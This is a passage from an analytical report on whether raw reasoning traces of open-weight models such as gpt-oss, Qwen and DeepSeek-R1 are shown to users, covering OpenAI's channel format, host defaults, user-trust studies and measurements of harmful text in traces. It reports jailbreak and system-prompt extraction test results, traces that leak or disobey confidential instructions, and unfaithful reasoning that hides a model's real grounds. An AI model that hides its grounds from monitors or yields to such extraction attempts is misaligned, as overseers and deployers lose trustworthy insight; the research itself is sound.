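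A hosted-only release leaves the developer in control of access to traces, even if it currently returns the full text. Alibaba could stop sending Qwen3.6-Plus's trace at any time, or send a summary instead. It cannot do this with Qwen3.8, because people already have copies of the model. Few of them can run the largest version, though. TecAdmin estimates that a model of that size needs well over a terabyte of graphics memory even after compression, so most deployers would depend on a host for the trace.

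Alibaba promised smaller open versions of Qwen4 when it launched Qwen4-Max, and released the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026. ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that a compressed version runs on a single graphics card and that the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Anyone with such a card can read any trace the model writes. But it is much smaller than Qwen4-Max, so its traces may be a poor guide to how the flagship reasons.

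## gpt-oss: full reasoning published with advice not to display it

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone who downloads them can read all of their reasoning. In half a dozen documents, OpenAI advises against showing that reasoning to end users, and it gives reasons in most of them. Alibaba's main guides for Qwen leave the decision to deployers.

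The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion and needs 16 GB, so it fits on some laptops. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b comes close to o4-mini on the main reasoning tests and that gpt-oss-20b does about as well as o3-mini. Paying customers could see only summaries of o3-mini's and o4-mini's reasoning, so OpenAI was releasing the raw reasoning of its open models while withholding that of paid models about equally strong. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he saw the open model as "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025).

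Deployers can set the level of reasoning to low, medium or high, but OpenAI describes no way to turn it off, though Alibaba does for many Qwen models. Lower settings shorten the traces but make the model perform worse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b solved 92.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME at the high setting and 50.4% at the low one.

### Three channels

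OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a text format called harmony, in which the model labels every message it writes with one of three channels. The label indicates who should be able to see the message. The analysis channel holds the reasoning trace, the final channel holds the answer, and the commentary channel holds most calls to the deployer's tools.

In a guide to the format, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks what 2 + 2 is. The model writes "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." in the analysis channel and "2 + 2 = 4." in the final channel. Only the final message is meant for the user.

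In the guide's second example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the deployer has given the model a function to look it up. The model notes in the analysis channel that it needs this function. In the commentary channel, it writes the name of the city in a form that software can read, then stops. The deployer's program runs the function and reports that it is sunny and 20 degrees. OpenAI's example ends there, but the model would presumably then write something like "It is sunny and 20 degrees in San Francisco" in the final channel. The note about the function is for the deployer, the city name is for the deployer's program, and the sentence about the weather is for the user.

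Before calling several tools, the model may also use the commentary channel to write a "preamble", a short plan that OpenAI wants users to see. In the guide's example, the plan is to create two files and then start a server. An application that displayed the whole channel would show users the tool calls along with these plans, and hiding the channel would remove both.

The analysis channel also normally contains gpt-oss's calls to the two tools OpenAI trained it on, a web browser and a Python interpreter. In its standard description of the Python tool, OpenAI tells the model that the user will not see the code, which is false if a deployer displays the analysis channel.

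### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI's wording varies in strength. In the harmony guide's table of channels, OpenAI tells deployers to "avoid showing" analysis messages to end users. Later in that guide, and in its guide to handling raw traces, it writes "should not". OpenAI is a little more permissive in the model card, where it asks developers not to show traces directly "without further filtering, moderation, or summarization", which leaves room for a cleaned-up trace.

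The advice appears in its mildest form on the download page for the larger model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* lists the full chain of thought among the model's highlights, recommends it for "easier debugging and increased trust in outputs", and adds that it is "not intended to be shown to end users". OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the introduction to the code repository, includes nearly the same note. Most deployers probably see these pages first, and neither includes a reason for the advice.

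The reasons in the other documents differ, as the table shows.

| Document | Invented content | Harmful text or text outside OpenAI's policies | Information that the answer should leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model card | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guide to harmony | No | Yes | No |
| Guide to raw traces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Download page | No | No | No |

The risk of harmful text is the only reason OpenAI gives every time it explains why gpt-oss's raw reasoning should not be shown to users. As with o1, the company left the reasoning untrained to keep it useful for monitoring, and it warns that the model therefore "has not been trained to the same safety standards" in its reasoning as in its answers.

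OpenAI publishes no figure for how often the traces of gpt-oss contain such text, just as it gave none for o1. The closest measure in the model card is a test of the model's output on difficult conversations that resemble real use. Language models graded whether the output was safe under OpenAI's policies. On requests about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.692 and o4-mini 0.658, so the graders judged roughly three outputs in ten unsafe. OpenAI does not specify whether the graders read the traces. If they read only the answers, which seems likely, a deployer whose users ask such questions needs to filter the answers too, and could run the traces through the same filter.

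### Invented content

In the model card, OpenAI puts its advice under the heading "Hallucinated chains of thought". The heading fits the section badly, because most of the section is about monitoring. OpenAI also counts language outside its safety policies as a kind of "hallucinated content". In this field, hallucinating means stating something false as if it were true, and a slur or instructions for a crime need not be false.

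Traces contain false statements. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an early reaction from Sherveen Mashayekhi, who typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song. It would "straight up think of a thousand other songs." A user who saw the trace might pick up several wrong titles, rather than learning only that the model could not help.

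But the answers also contain false statements. Without being able to look anything up, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of questions wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answered 91% wrong. A deployer that accepts this risk in the answers cannot object to traces just because they are sometimes wrong. A better objection is that a trace contains guesses the model later rejects, and a reader who stops halfway may mistake one for the conclusion. A label or a collapsed panel might fix most of this presentation problem.

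### Instructions that leak through the trace

A trace may also reveal what the deployer has told the model to keep confidential. OpenAI did not mention this risk when it explained why it hid o1's reasoning, nor did Microsoft in its warning about DeepSeek-R1. Deployers who write long instructions for their assistants may worry about it more than about harmful text.

In an example from the launch post, the deployer instructs the model never to say the word "5" in any form, and to use a random decimal between 4 and 5 if necessary. The user then asks the model to count to 5. In the trace, gpt-oss-120b repeats the rule, writes "5" several times and "five" once, and considers what to say instead. Its answer counts to four and ends with "about 4.9".

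The user then asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". In its trace, the model works out the answer letter by letter and debates whether the rule covers the word as well as the numeral. It decides that the rule covers both and replies with a roundabout sentence that ends at 4.73. OpenAI comments that the model follows such instructions reliably in its output but "will often explicitly disobey instructions in its CoT".

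A company's rules may be more serious than the joke rule about 5. Suppose an airline instructs its assistant to offer vouchers first and to mention cash refunds only if the customer insists. The assistant might follow this instruction in its answers while writing in the trace, "The customer hasn't insisted yet, so offer the voucher." A traveller who could read that would know to insist on a refund.

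Better safety training would not obviously fix this. A model that reasons through its instructions in text has to write about them to apply them, and the trace helps the airline's developers see which rule the model applied. The developers and the travellers have opposite interests in this text, so the airline has a good reason to show it only to the developers. That reason is weaker for an application without confidential instructions, such as a tool for checking mathematical proofs.

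### Tests of how well the model keeps instructions

Several tests in the model card seem relevant to leakage. Harmony ranks the system message highest, then the developer message, which holds the deployer's instructions, and then the user message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples in which these messages conflicted and rewarded it for following the higher-ranked one. This ranking matters to hosts, which can use the system message to set rules that their customers cannot override, and to deployers, which need their rules to hold against their users.

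In the system-prompt extraction test, a user's message tries to get the model to reveal its exact system message. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.832, gpt-oss-20b 0.881 and o4-mini 0.993, where higher is better. If the scores are shares of attempts resisted, gpt-oss-120b revealed its system message in about 17 of every 100 attempts, gpt-oss-20b in about 12, and o4-mini in fewer than one.

In another test, the system message forbids the model to write "access granted" unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user tries to make it write the phrase anyway. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780, gpt-oss-20b 0.639 and o4-mini 0.917. The open models did much better when the deployer's message contained a password to protect. On that test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000, gpt-oss-20b 0.946 and o4-mini 0.947.

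These tests measure how the model behaves when a user tries to override its instructions, not what the trace would disclose. A model can think about the password at length in its trace, keep it out of the answer, and pass. OpenAI does not explicitly say that it scored only the answers, but a model that often breaks its instructions in the trace could hardly score 1.000 if the trace counted. A deployer that displayed the analysis channel could not rely on any of these scores.

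The results also show the limits of hiding the trace, since the 0.832 score means that a persistent user can sometimes get the instructions from the answer alone. OpenAI concedes that a deployer may be less able to stop misuse of gpt-oss through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini, and suggests further training as a remedy. thezvi judged that on these tests the larger model "does okay" and the smaller one "does poorly". That is fair for most of the tests, though the smaller model was better at keeping its system message secret.

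### Why the deployer needs the trace anyway

OpenAI asks hosts to leave the trace in the replies they send to deployers, because gpt-oss calls tools in the middle of its reasoning. Asking hosts to strip it out would have avoided some of these problems.

As with DeepSeek's V4, the deployer's program must therefore send the model its earlier reasoning along with the tool's result. In the San Francisco example, OpenAI sends back the line about needing the weather function.

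Losing a line like that would do little damage with one tool call, but it would do more in an example from the launch post. A user asks gpt-oss-120b for a detail of its own design that has leaked onto the internet. The model searches, finds nothing directly relevant, and calls its browsing tool 27 more times in a row before it answers. Without its notes, it could not tell at each step what it had already tried or why.

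OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that serve the models, calls returning the raw trace the most important condition for accurate performance. It comes with a script that sends a host requests that need tools, then checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the replies had the right form. If a host removed the traces out of caution, its customers' tools would probably work badly.

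OpenAI tells deployers to drop earlier analysis messages from the conversation once gpt-oss has written a message in the final channel. A company using gpt-oss, unlike one using DeepSeek's V4 with tools, can therefore delete the raw reasoning after each answer if it doesn't want a log for debugging or monitoring.

### A summary for the user

OpenAI recommends showing users a summary of the kind it shows in ChatGPT. A second model summarizes the raw trace and blocks anything harmful. OpenAI extended its Responses API format so that a host can send both texts in one reply, and the deployer keeps the raw trace and displays the summary. In the sample reply, the raw trace begins "The user asked me to think" and the summary has the heading "Calculating volume of gold for Pluto layer".

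The gpt-oss release does not include a model for writing these summaries, so the deployer has to run and pay for one or find a host that does. The summary field in the format is optional. A second model is a small cost for a large company, but it may be impractical for someone who chose gpt-oss-20b because it runs in 16 GB of memory. In that case, the sensible choice is to show no reasoning.

A summary is also a less complete remedy than OpenAI suggests. In the same paragraph, OpenAI gives the disclosure of instructions as a reason to hide the trace and describes a summariser that blocks harmful content, but it does not explain how a summary would prevent the disclosure. A faithful summary of the counting example might be "Counting to five without using the word", which reveals the rule. Deployers would have to tell the summariser which instructions are confidential and check that it leaves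 them out. An error in the trace can also pass into the summary, where the reader no longer sees the model correct it.

### How much the advice can do

OpenAI cannot enforce this advice. It released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell them and has no clause about displaying reasoning. A separate usage policy also applies, but OpenAI does not make hiding the trace a condition of use in any of these documents. It only recommends doing so and explains why, so a deployer that disagrees can show the analysis channel publicly.

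The advice leaves filtering to the deployer. OpenAI writes in the model card that companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products, and that others will make their own decisions about safety. Its help centre describes open-weight deployments as "self-managed and self-serviced", and OpenAI offers no help with setting them up. Hosts may not add filters either. In *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, a notice for IBM's customers, Ruiz and Patel write that the models come without content filters and that users should add their own safeguards. They also present the full reasoning as a benefit that lets "users" see how the model reached a conclusion. They may mean developers, but a reader could easily take this as an invitation to show the trace to everyone.

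The advice does not apply to someone who runs gpt-oss-20b on a laptop for private use, because that person is both the deployer and the end user. They have no secret instructions to protect, and a harmful passage could reach only the person who asked for it.

OpenAI follows its own advice with end users, since ChatGPT shows them summaries. Its treatment of deployers is harder to reconcile with what it writes about gpt-oss. It gives gpt-oss deployers the raw reasoning, trusts them to keep it from users, and tells them that the full trace makes debugging easier and outputs easier to trust. Simon Willison said he had lost almost exactly these benefits with o1. OpenAI could also give deployers who pay for o4-mini its raw reasoning with the same warning, but it doesn't.

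None of the three reasons in the gpt-oss documents explains why OpenAI lets deployers see gpt-oss's raw reasoning but not o4-mini's. Harmful text, invented facts and leaked instructions are reasons to keep a trace from end users, not from deployers, who already know their own instructions. One possible explanation is responsibility. If a customer's application displayed an ugly passage from o4-mini, the text would have come from OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could not be sure that every customer would follow advice not to display it. But OpenAI accepted the same uncertainty with gpt-oss, which also carries its name. The other possible explanation is competitive advantage, which Kevin Weil had publicly acknowledged six months earlier. OpenAI does not list it among its reasons for the gpt-oss advice, where it would hardly apply, because a rival can run gpt-oss and generate the traces itself.

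### Critics and defenders

thezvi called the release "a huge mistake", and the raw traces were a large part of his case. He argued that the model card leaves out the danger of distillation, and that "raw, unfiltered reasoning traces" from models this good and this cheap would help Chinese laboratories catch up. The advice against display does nothing about that, since a laboratory that trains on the traces has no end users to show them to.

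He did praise OpenAI for leaving the traces untrained, but he worried that, since anyone can train gpt-oss further, some people would train it on how its reasoning looks. The traces of such a version might read better but be less useful for monitoring. Someone might also remove the model's refusals of harmful requests, and its traces would then probably be worse than the ones OpenAI had in mind. A deployer that downloads a modified copy therefore cannot assume that OpenAI's description of the traces still fits.

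The two defenders of the release whom thezvi quotes do not comment on the display advice in the quoted passages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company for testing versions of the model it had deliberately trained to misbehave and for publishing which outside recommendations it had rejected. David Manheim, who dislikes the open release of leading models, thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible" and called that "a very low bar".

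The counting example is the main support for the advice, and it is a good one. The model obeys its deployer in the answer but reveals the deployer's instruction in the trace, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the example. The argument about harmful text is plausible, but OpenAI gives no numbers for it, so a deployer has to trust the company or run its own tests.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and later releases

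On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released a second pair of open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. These are versions of gpt-oss trained further for the single job of classifying text under a policy that a developer writes. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the model reads the policy and the text together and reasons about how to classify the text. A forum could use the model to find posts that break its rules.

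Here the trace is for the developer, who may want to know why the model flagged a post. The Decoder reported that developers could see exactly how the models reach their decisions and check them more easily. "Exactly" is too strong, because a trace shows how a model reached its decision only if it is faithful, as OpenAI cautioned in 2024. But a trace still gives moderators a written reason they can dispute, unlike a bare score.

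OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends against letting users talk to these models directly. OpenAI tested them as chatbots anyway because it knew it could not stop people from using an open model that way.

The new models could also supply part of what the August release lacked. A deployer could write a policy against harmful text and any mention of its confidential instructions, then have gpt-oss-safeguard check each trace or summary before a user sees it. The deployer would also have to protect gpt-oss-safeguard's own raw trace, which might well mention those instructions.

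OpenAI does not seem to have published a stronger open-weight language model since gpt-oss. Its documentation page *gpt-oss-120b* still called that model its most powerful open-weight one in September 2026. The releases OpenAI listed between July and early November 2026 included several new closed models in the GPT-6 series, but it described none of them as open-weight. Outsiders can still study gpt-oss to learn what OpenAI's hidden traces are like, but it shows how the company's models reasoned in the summer of 2025.

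## What hosts, applications and readers do with raw reasoning

OpenAI's advice about gpt-oss and Microsoft's warning about R1 are both meant for deployers. But when a deployer rents a model from a host, the host handles the trace first. The host runs the model, and its parser separates the trace from the answer. The host's interface then returns the trace in its own field, leaves it out, or returns it mixed into the answer. The deployer's application displays any trace it receives, hides it behind a button, or drops it. Either company can keep the trace from the end user or let it through by accident.

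Separating the reasoning from the answer depends on the host choosing the right parser. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, a guide to model-serving software, the host must name a parser in the server's settings before the software will split the output. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* lists parsers by model family because families mark their traces differently.

### What hosts return by default

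OpenAI asked hosts of gpt-oss to follow OpenRouter's convention, which returns the trace in a field called "reasoning" unless the deployer excludes it. Excluding it saves no money, because the model still writes the tokens and OpenRouter still charges for them. The setting works only on Chat Completions, the request format that most hosts have copied from OpenAI. On the newer Responses format, OpenRouter ignores the setting, always returns the reasoning and tells deployers to filter it out. A company that moved its application to Responses without noticing this would start receiving traces it thought it had excluded.

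Cerebras' *Reasoning*, a guide for that host's customers, describes three formats that deployers can choose from. "Parsed" puts the trace in a separate field, "raw" puts it before the answer in the same text, and "hidden" omits it, though the model still writes it. Cerebras offers "hidden" for only two of the six models in the guide, gpt-oss-120b and GLM 5.3 Flash. A deployer that uses Kimi K3 always gets the trace, and has to remove it in its own application if it doesn't want users to see it.

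Groq, another host, uses the same three names with a different default. The settings table in Groq's *Reasoning* gives "raw" as the default, so a plain request to a Qwen model should return the trace inside the answer text, between a pair of tags. Elsewhere the guide gives the separate field as the default, so a deployer should test which one applies. In Groq's example of the raw format, someone asks how airplanes fly and adds "Be concise." The model writes a few hundred words of notes, including a note that the user wants a short answer, and then a short paragraph. An application that printed the text as it arrived would show the user all of it. For gpt-oss, Groq does not support the three formats and returns the trace in a separate field, though a different setting leaves the trace out.

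In the examples in Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models*, some models return the reasoning trace separately and others return it at the start of the answer.

| Host | gpt-oss | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Separate field | Separate field |
| Cerebras | Separate field | Separate field, except that Gemma 4 does not reason unless asked |
| Groq | Separate field | Inside the answer, according to the settings table |
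| Google Cloud | Separate field | Inside the answer for DeepSeek-R1-0528, DeepSeek-V3.1 and MiniMax M2; separate field for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Next and GLM 4.7 |

All four hosts send deployers gpt-oss's raw trace unless the deployer opts out, and they keep it out of the answer. OpenAI's request seems to have worked, at least broadly.

Hosts use different names for the field that contains the reasoning trace. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog from August 2025, describes an attempt to compare gpt-oss's reasoning across hosts, which ran into trouble as soon as its author tried to collect the traces. vLLM and xAI called the field "reasoning_content", Ollama called it "thinking" and Groq called it "reasoning". The post attributes the inconsistency to OpenAI. Most hosts had adopted Chat Completions, but OpenAI did not return reasoning in that format, so there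 was no standard field for the trace and each host made up its own. Mozilla.ai offers a software library that translates the names, which gives it a reason to stress the problem, but an application that looks for the wrong name does find no trace. Since its users see nothing odd, the deployer may not notice that its monitoring logs are empty.

### What applications show

DeepSeek's own app showed R1's trace before the answer. Much of the software people use with open models also lets them read the trace, but usually displays it less prominently.

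Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. Its interface returns the trace and the answer separately, and its makers suggest that an application might "animate the model thinking" or hide the trace entirely. According to an earlier edition of Ollama's guide, thinking is on by default on the command line, and users who don't want to read it can choose the "hidethinking" option.

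Open WebUI is a chat application that people can connect to Ollama or to a host. According to Open WebUI's *Reasoning & Thinking Models*, the application looks for pairs of tags in the model's output and moves the text between them into a collapsible block labelled "Thought" or "Thinking". SillyTavern, another chat application, also keeps traces in collapsed blocks by default, and users can set them to open automatically.

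All three therefore make the trace available to the end user by default. Ollama's command line prints it, and the two chat applications put it one click away. Collapsing the trace does not remove harmful text or leaked instructions, which anyone can read by expanding the block. That matters most where an organisation runs the software for other people, as Open WebUI's administrator's panel allows. An administrator who wants to hide the trace might turn off Open WebUI's tag detection, but this would presumably move the trace into the answer, because Open WebUI treats tags it does not recognise as ordinary text.

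Pydantic, which makes a framework for building applications, keeps gpt-oss's raw reasoning out of its main field for thinking and cites OpenAI's guidance as the reason. If a host sends no summary, that field stays empty and the raw text goes into a separate record of provider details. Developers can still find it there for debugging, but an application that displays the main field will not show it by accident.

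### When reasoning lands in the answer

These arrangements all depend on the software detecting where the trace ends. When it fails to, the user sees the trace as part of the answer. In Open WebUI's example, a user asks for code that keeps a web page's heading in place during scrolling. The reply opens, "Okay, the user wants a code snippet", and continues with the model's deliberations before it gets to the code. According to Open WebUI, most such errors occur when the reply arrives all at once instead of word by word, because the tagged text is then separated from the answer only if the server has already done it.

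Small differences in format can cause the same error. On Google Cloud, DeepSeek-V3.1 writes a closing tag after its trace but no opening tag. A program that looks for a pair of tags, as Open WebUI does by default, would probably not detect the trace and so would not collapse it. When a deployer requests gpt-oss's output in the raw format, Cerebras returns the trace and the answer with no separator, so a program can't reliably tell where the answer starts.

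In those cases the model wrote its text in the right order, but the software failed to separate the reasoning from the answer. Sometimes the model may be at fault. Ronacher points out that where the reasoning goes is "a learned convention", so a model can break it. In a thread on Groq's community forum, a user of gpt-oss-120b reported that about four replies in ten began with gibberish or fragments of reasoning, although he had set the format to "hidden". Someone who tried to help could not reproduce the fault, but others had seen it in long conversations with many tools, and one had seen it with a single tool. Groq does not support the "hidden" setting for gpt-oss, but that alone would not explain the reports, since Groq would then have returned the trace in its usual separate field.

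A second forum post, *Model garbage response*, quotes one of these replies. It contains a string of dots, a remark that the response appears garbled, the note "Need to output proper final spoken reply", a draft of the sentence, and then the sentence itself: "Your report has been sent successfully." The word "spoken" suggests a voice assistant, so a customer may have heard the notes read aloud. On NVIDIA's developer forum, another user of gpt-oss-120b found the marker that ends a reply printed as text in the answer, and the reasoning field missing. These are individual complaints, often without enough detail to establish the cause, and they don't show how common the fault is.

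The opposite mistake also occurs. A user started a discussion on the gpt-oss-120b download page after comparing the model's chat template with OpenAI's guide to harmony. The template treated any text before a tool call as reasoning, so when it passed the conversation back to the model, it put preambles meant for users, such as a plan the user had already read, in the analysis channel.

A deployer that wants to follow OpenAI's advice therefore has to drop the trace and also check the answers. Searching each answer for stray tags is easy and catches the most common error, but it would not catch the voice assistant's notes, which had no tags around them.

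### Do traces help people judge an answer?

Several studies look at what people do with reasoning they can read, which bears on OpenAI's user-experience reason for hiding traces. The most useful is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), because it includes real traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, and answers with no explanation.

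Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. R1 had answered four of the eight correctly, and the participants had to judge which answers were right, earning $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answer, one also saw the raw trace, and one saw a summary of the trace written by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups read explanations that DeepSeek-V3 had written afterwards. One of these groups read an argument that the answer was right, and the other read arguments for and against it.

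| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when the answer was right | Accepted when the answer was wrong | All judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and raise false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but their figures do not support this. People who read the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted right answers much more often. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was 41.9% in the trace group and 47.3% in the answer-only group, the highest of the five groups.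 Palod and colleagues attribute the second figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but all five groups came from the same pool, and the purpose of a baseline is to show how such people do without help.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against than when they saw the trace, but the evidence for this difference is thin. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap amounts to seven answers, and the main text reports no tests of whether such gaps could be due to chance. The relevant comparison for the practice of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is between the trace and its summary. Participants judged slightly better with the trace, by about four points. That gap is too small to show that traces are better, but it doesn't support the idea that a summary protects readers from being misled.

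The participants' opinions of the traces are more favourable to OpenAI. They rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, against 64.0% for the summary and 83.0% for the argument written afterwards, which was unrelated to how R1 had worked. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgments were correct only 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were correct 66.7% of the time. Clear, fluent traces apparently made people less careful. Muddled ones made them suspicious, often with good reason, and a summariser that tidied every trace would remove that warning.

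Half the answers were wrong by design, which is far from ordinary use. If a model is right eight times in ten, someone who accepts every answer will score 80%, well above any group in the experiment. The study is more informative about hard questions on which the model is unreliable.

### Readable formats and hidden errors

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested the suspicion about tidiness more directly. They prompted GPT-5 to present its reasoning in six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step working, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. From 140 candidate problems, they kept only the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so that no format would look better because its answers were more accurate. They then planted a single error, such as a miscalculation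 or a false premise, in some versions of nine problems, producing 42 flawed texts. Fifty participants looked for errors, marked where they were, and rated how much they trusted what they had read.

Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they found errors better with plain step-by-step working. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for errors, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. A developer that chooses its display by asking users which they like might therefore make checking harder.

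The texts in this study were written by GPT-5 to be read and averaged about four steps, so they were not raw traces. Lim and colleagues give some reason to distrust polished presentation, but they did not test whether anyone can find an error in a long, untidy trace.

Two other studies suggest why readers misjudge displayed reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed reasoning about moral questions. Participants who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more also caught fewer errors, so their trust seemed to depend on the conclusion and not the quality of the argument. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, since someone who misses an error has no reason to lose trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants used chatbots that displayed their thinking, and many took the time spent on it as a sign of effort. When the displayed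 thinking stressed expertise, they described trusting the chatbot more and being more willing to accept its suggestions. When it stressed emotional support, they felt that the chatbot was pausing to think about them. Both reactions are to the display itself and would occur whether or not the advice was good.

The studies give modest support to the user-experience reason for not showing raw reasoning. People find raw traces less helpful than tidier explanations, and they can trust a fluent trace more than they should. But they can also place too much trust in summaries and explanations written afterwards, so these findings support care with any displayed reasoning, not just raw traces.

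### Whether the trace gives the real grounds

Even a careful reader can learn only what the trace contains. A model computes its answer partly from the trace, but something it never writes down can also influence the answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, for the finding that models are not always faithful to their traces. They also cite experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

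Google Cloud's guide gives two examples of this difficulty. Asked "Who are you?", gpt-oss-120b replies that it is ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture. Its trace includes the note "Possibly mention the version (GPT-4)", so a developer can see the mistake developing. MiniMax M2, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, answers the same question by saying that it is ChatGPT and that OpenAI created it. Its trace contains a plan to give "my name, my core function, and my purpose" in a confident tone, but no mention of ChatGPT or OpenAI. The most likely explanation is that the model's training text included many replies by ChatGPT, but a reader couldn't learn that from the trace.

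## Experiments on harmful text and private data in reasoning traces

Microsoft and OpenAI both gave harmful text as a reason for caution about displaying raw traces, but neither said how common it is. Outside researchers measured it, and the first groups published results within weeks of R1's release. Most sent the models harmful requests and had another language model judge the trace and the answer separately. Others gave models private records and searched the traces for that data.

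### How often R1's traces were harmful

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first of these experiments in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They tested the full R1 and R1-70b, the largest of the models that DeepSeek distilled from it. They used four sets of prompts: AIR-Bench's 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company policies, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 tests of whether a model will write or run dangerous code, and 810 jailbreaks. GPT-4o judged every trace and answer with the same instructions. On the first three sets, it was to count a text as safe only if nothing in it would help with the request.

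Zhou and colleagues publish the share of safe texts. Turned round, their figures give these shares of harmful ones:

| Prompts | R1, answers | R1, traces | R1-70b, answers | R1-70b, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 48.4% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 92.6% | 95.2% | 77.7% | 79.8% |
| Dangerous code | 50.4% | 61.1% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 66.8% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

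The traces were harmful more often than the answers in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points. That supports Microsoft's warning, but the difference was small compared with how often the answers themselves were harmful. A deployer that hid R1's traces but left its answers unfiltered would still have shown users harmful text in about half of the AIR-Bench cases. OpenAI's o3-mini gave harmful answers to only 29.9% of the AIR-Bench prompts, but its traces could not be compared because OpenAI does not release them in raw form.

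The exact numbers need some caution because Zhou and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that 73.9% of the jailbreaks succeeded against R1, which does not match the 66.8% rate of harmful answers in the comparison with traces.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how harmful text in the trace relates to harmful text in the answer. They ran seven R1 models, from a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters to the full model with 671 billion, on 310 plain requests for forbidden help (StrongReject) and 250 jailbreaks (WildJailbreak). To judge the outputs they used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text. They had first compared four such classifiers with human labels on 272 replies, and Llama Guard had the highest agreement, at 88.2%.

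| Reply | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Only the trace harmful | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the answer harmful | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Trace and answer both harmful | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On the plain requests, 57.2% of traces and 36.5% of answers were harmful. More than a third of the replies with a safe answer had a harmful trace. On the jailbreaks, the two rates were almost equal, at 44.6% and 43.0%. Perhaps the models had learned to refuse an obvious request by the time they reached the answer, whereas a good jailbreak worked on both the trace and the answer. But Zhou and colleagues found the widest gap between traces and answers on jailbreaks, so this can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft's test of R1 had found that traces were harmful slightly less often than answers. The size of the gap evidently depends on the prompts and on the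 judge's criteria for harm.

Jiang and colleagues pool results from all seven models, but the small ones produced harmful text far more often than the full R1. Llama Guard classified 80.8% of the smallest model's whole replies to StrongReject as unsafe, compared with 15.3% of the full R1's. A company that uses the full R1 should therefore expect fewer harmful traces on requests of this kind than the pooled figures suggest, while someone who runs a distilled version on a laptop should expect more.

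### When the refusal comes after the harm

The advice not to show raw reasoning to users is meant for replies that have a harmful trace and a safe answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks R1 how to break into the computer networks of the United Nations. In the trace, the model names a common method, then a less direct one, which it compares with a famous past attack. It then writes that all this is illegal and unethical, and that it should respond without giving harmful information. Its answer is a one-sentence refusal.

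A user who sees only the answer gets none of the methods listed in the trace. If the application shows the trace as the model writes it, the user reads them before the model decides not to supply them. A filter on the answer would not help, since the answer is harmless. The deployer would have to either delay the trace until a filter has checked it or withdraw it afterwards and risk that someone has already copied it, the same choice DeepSeek faced with political text.

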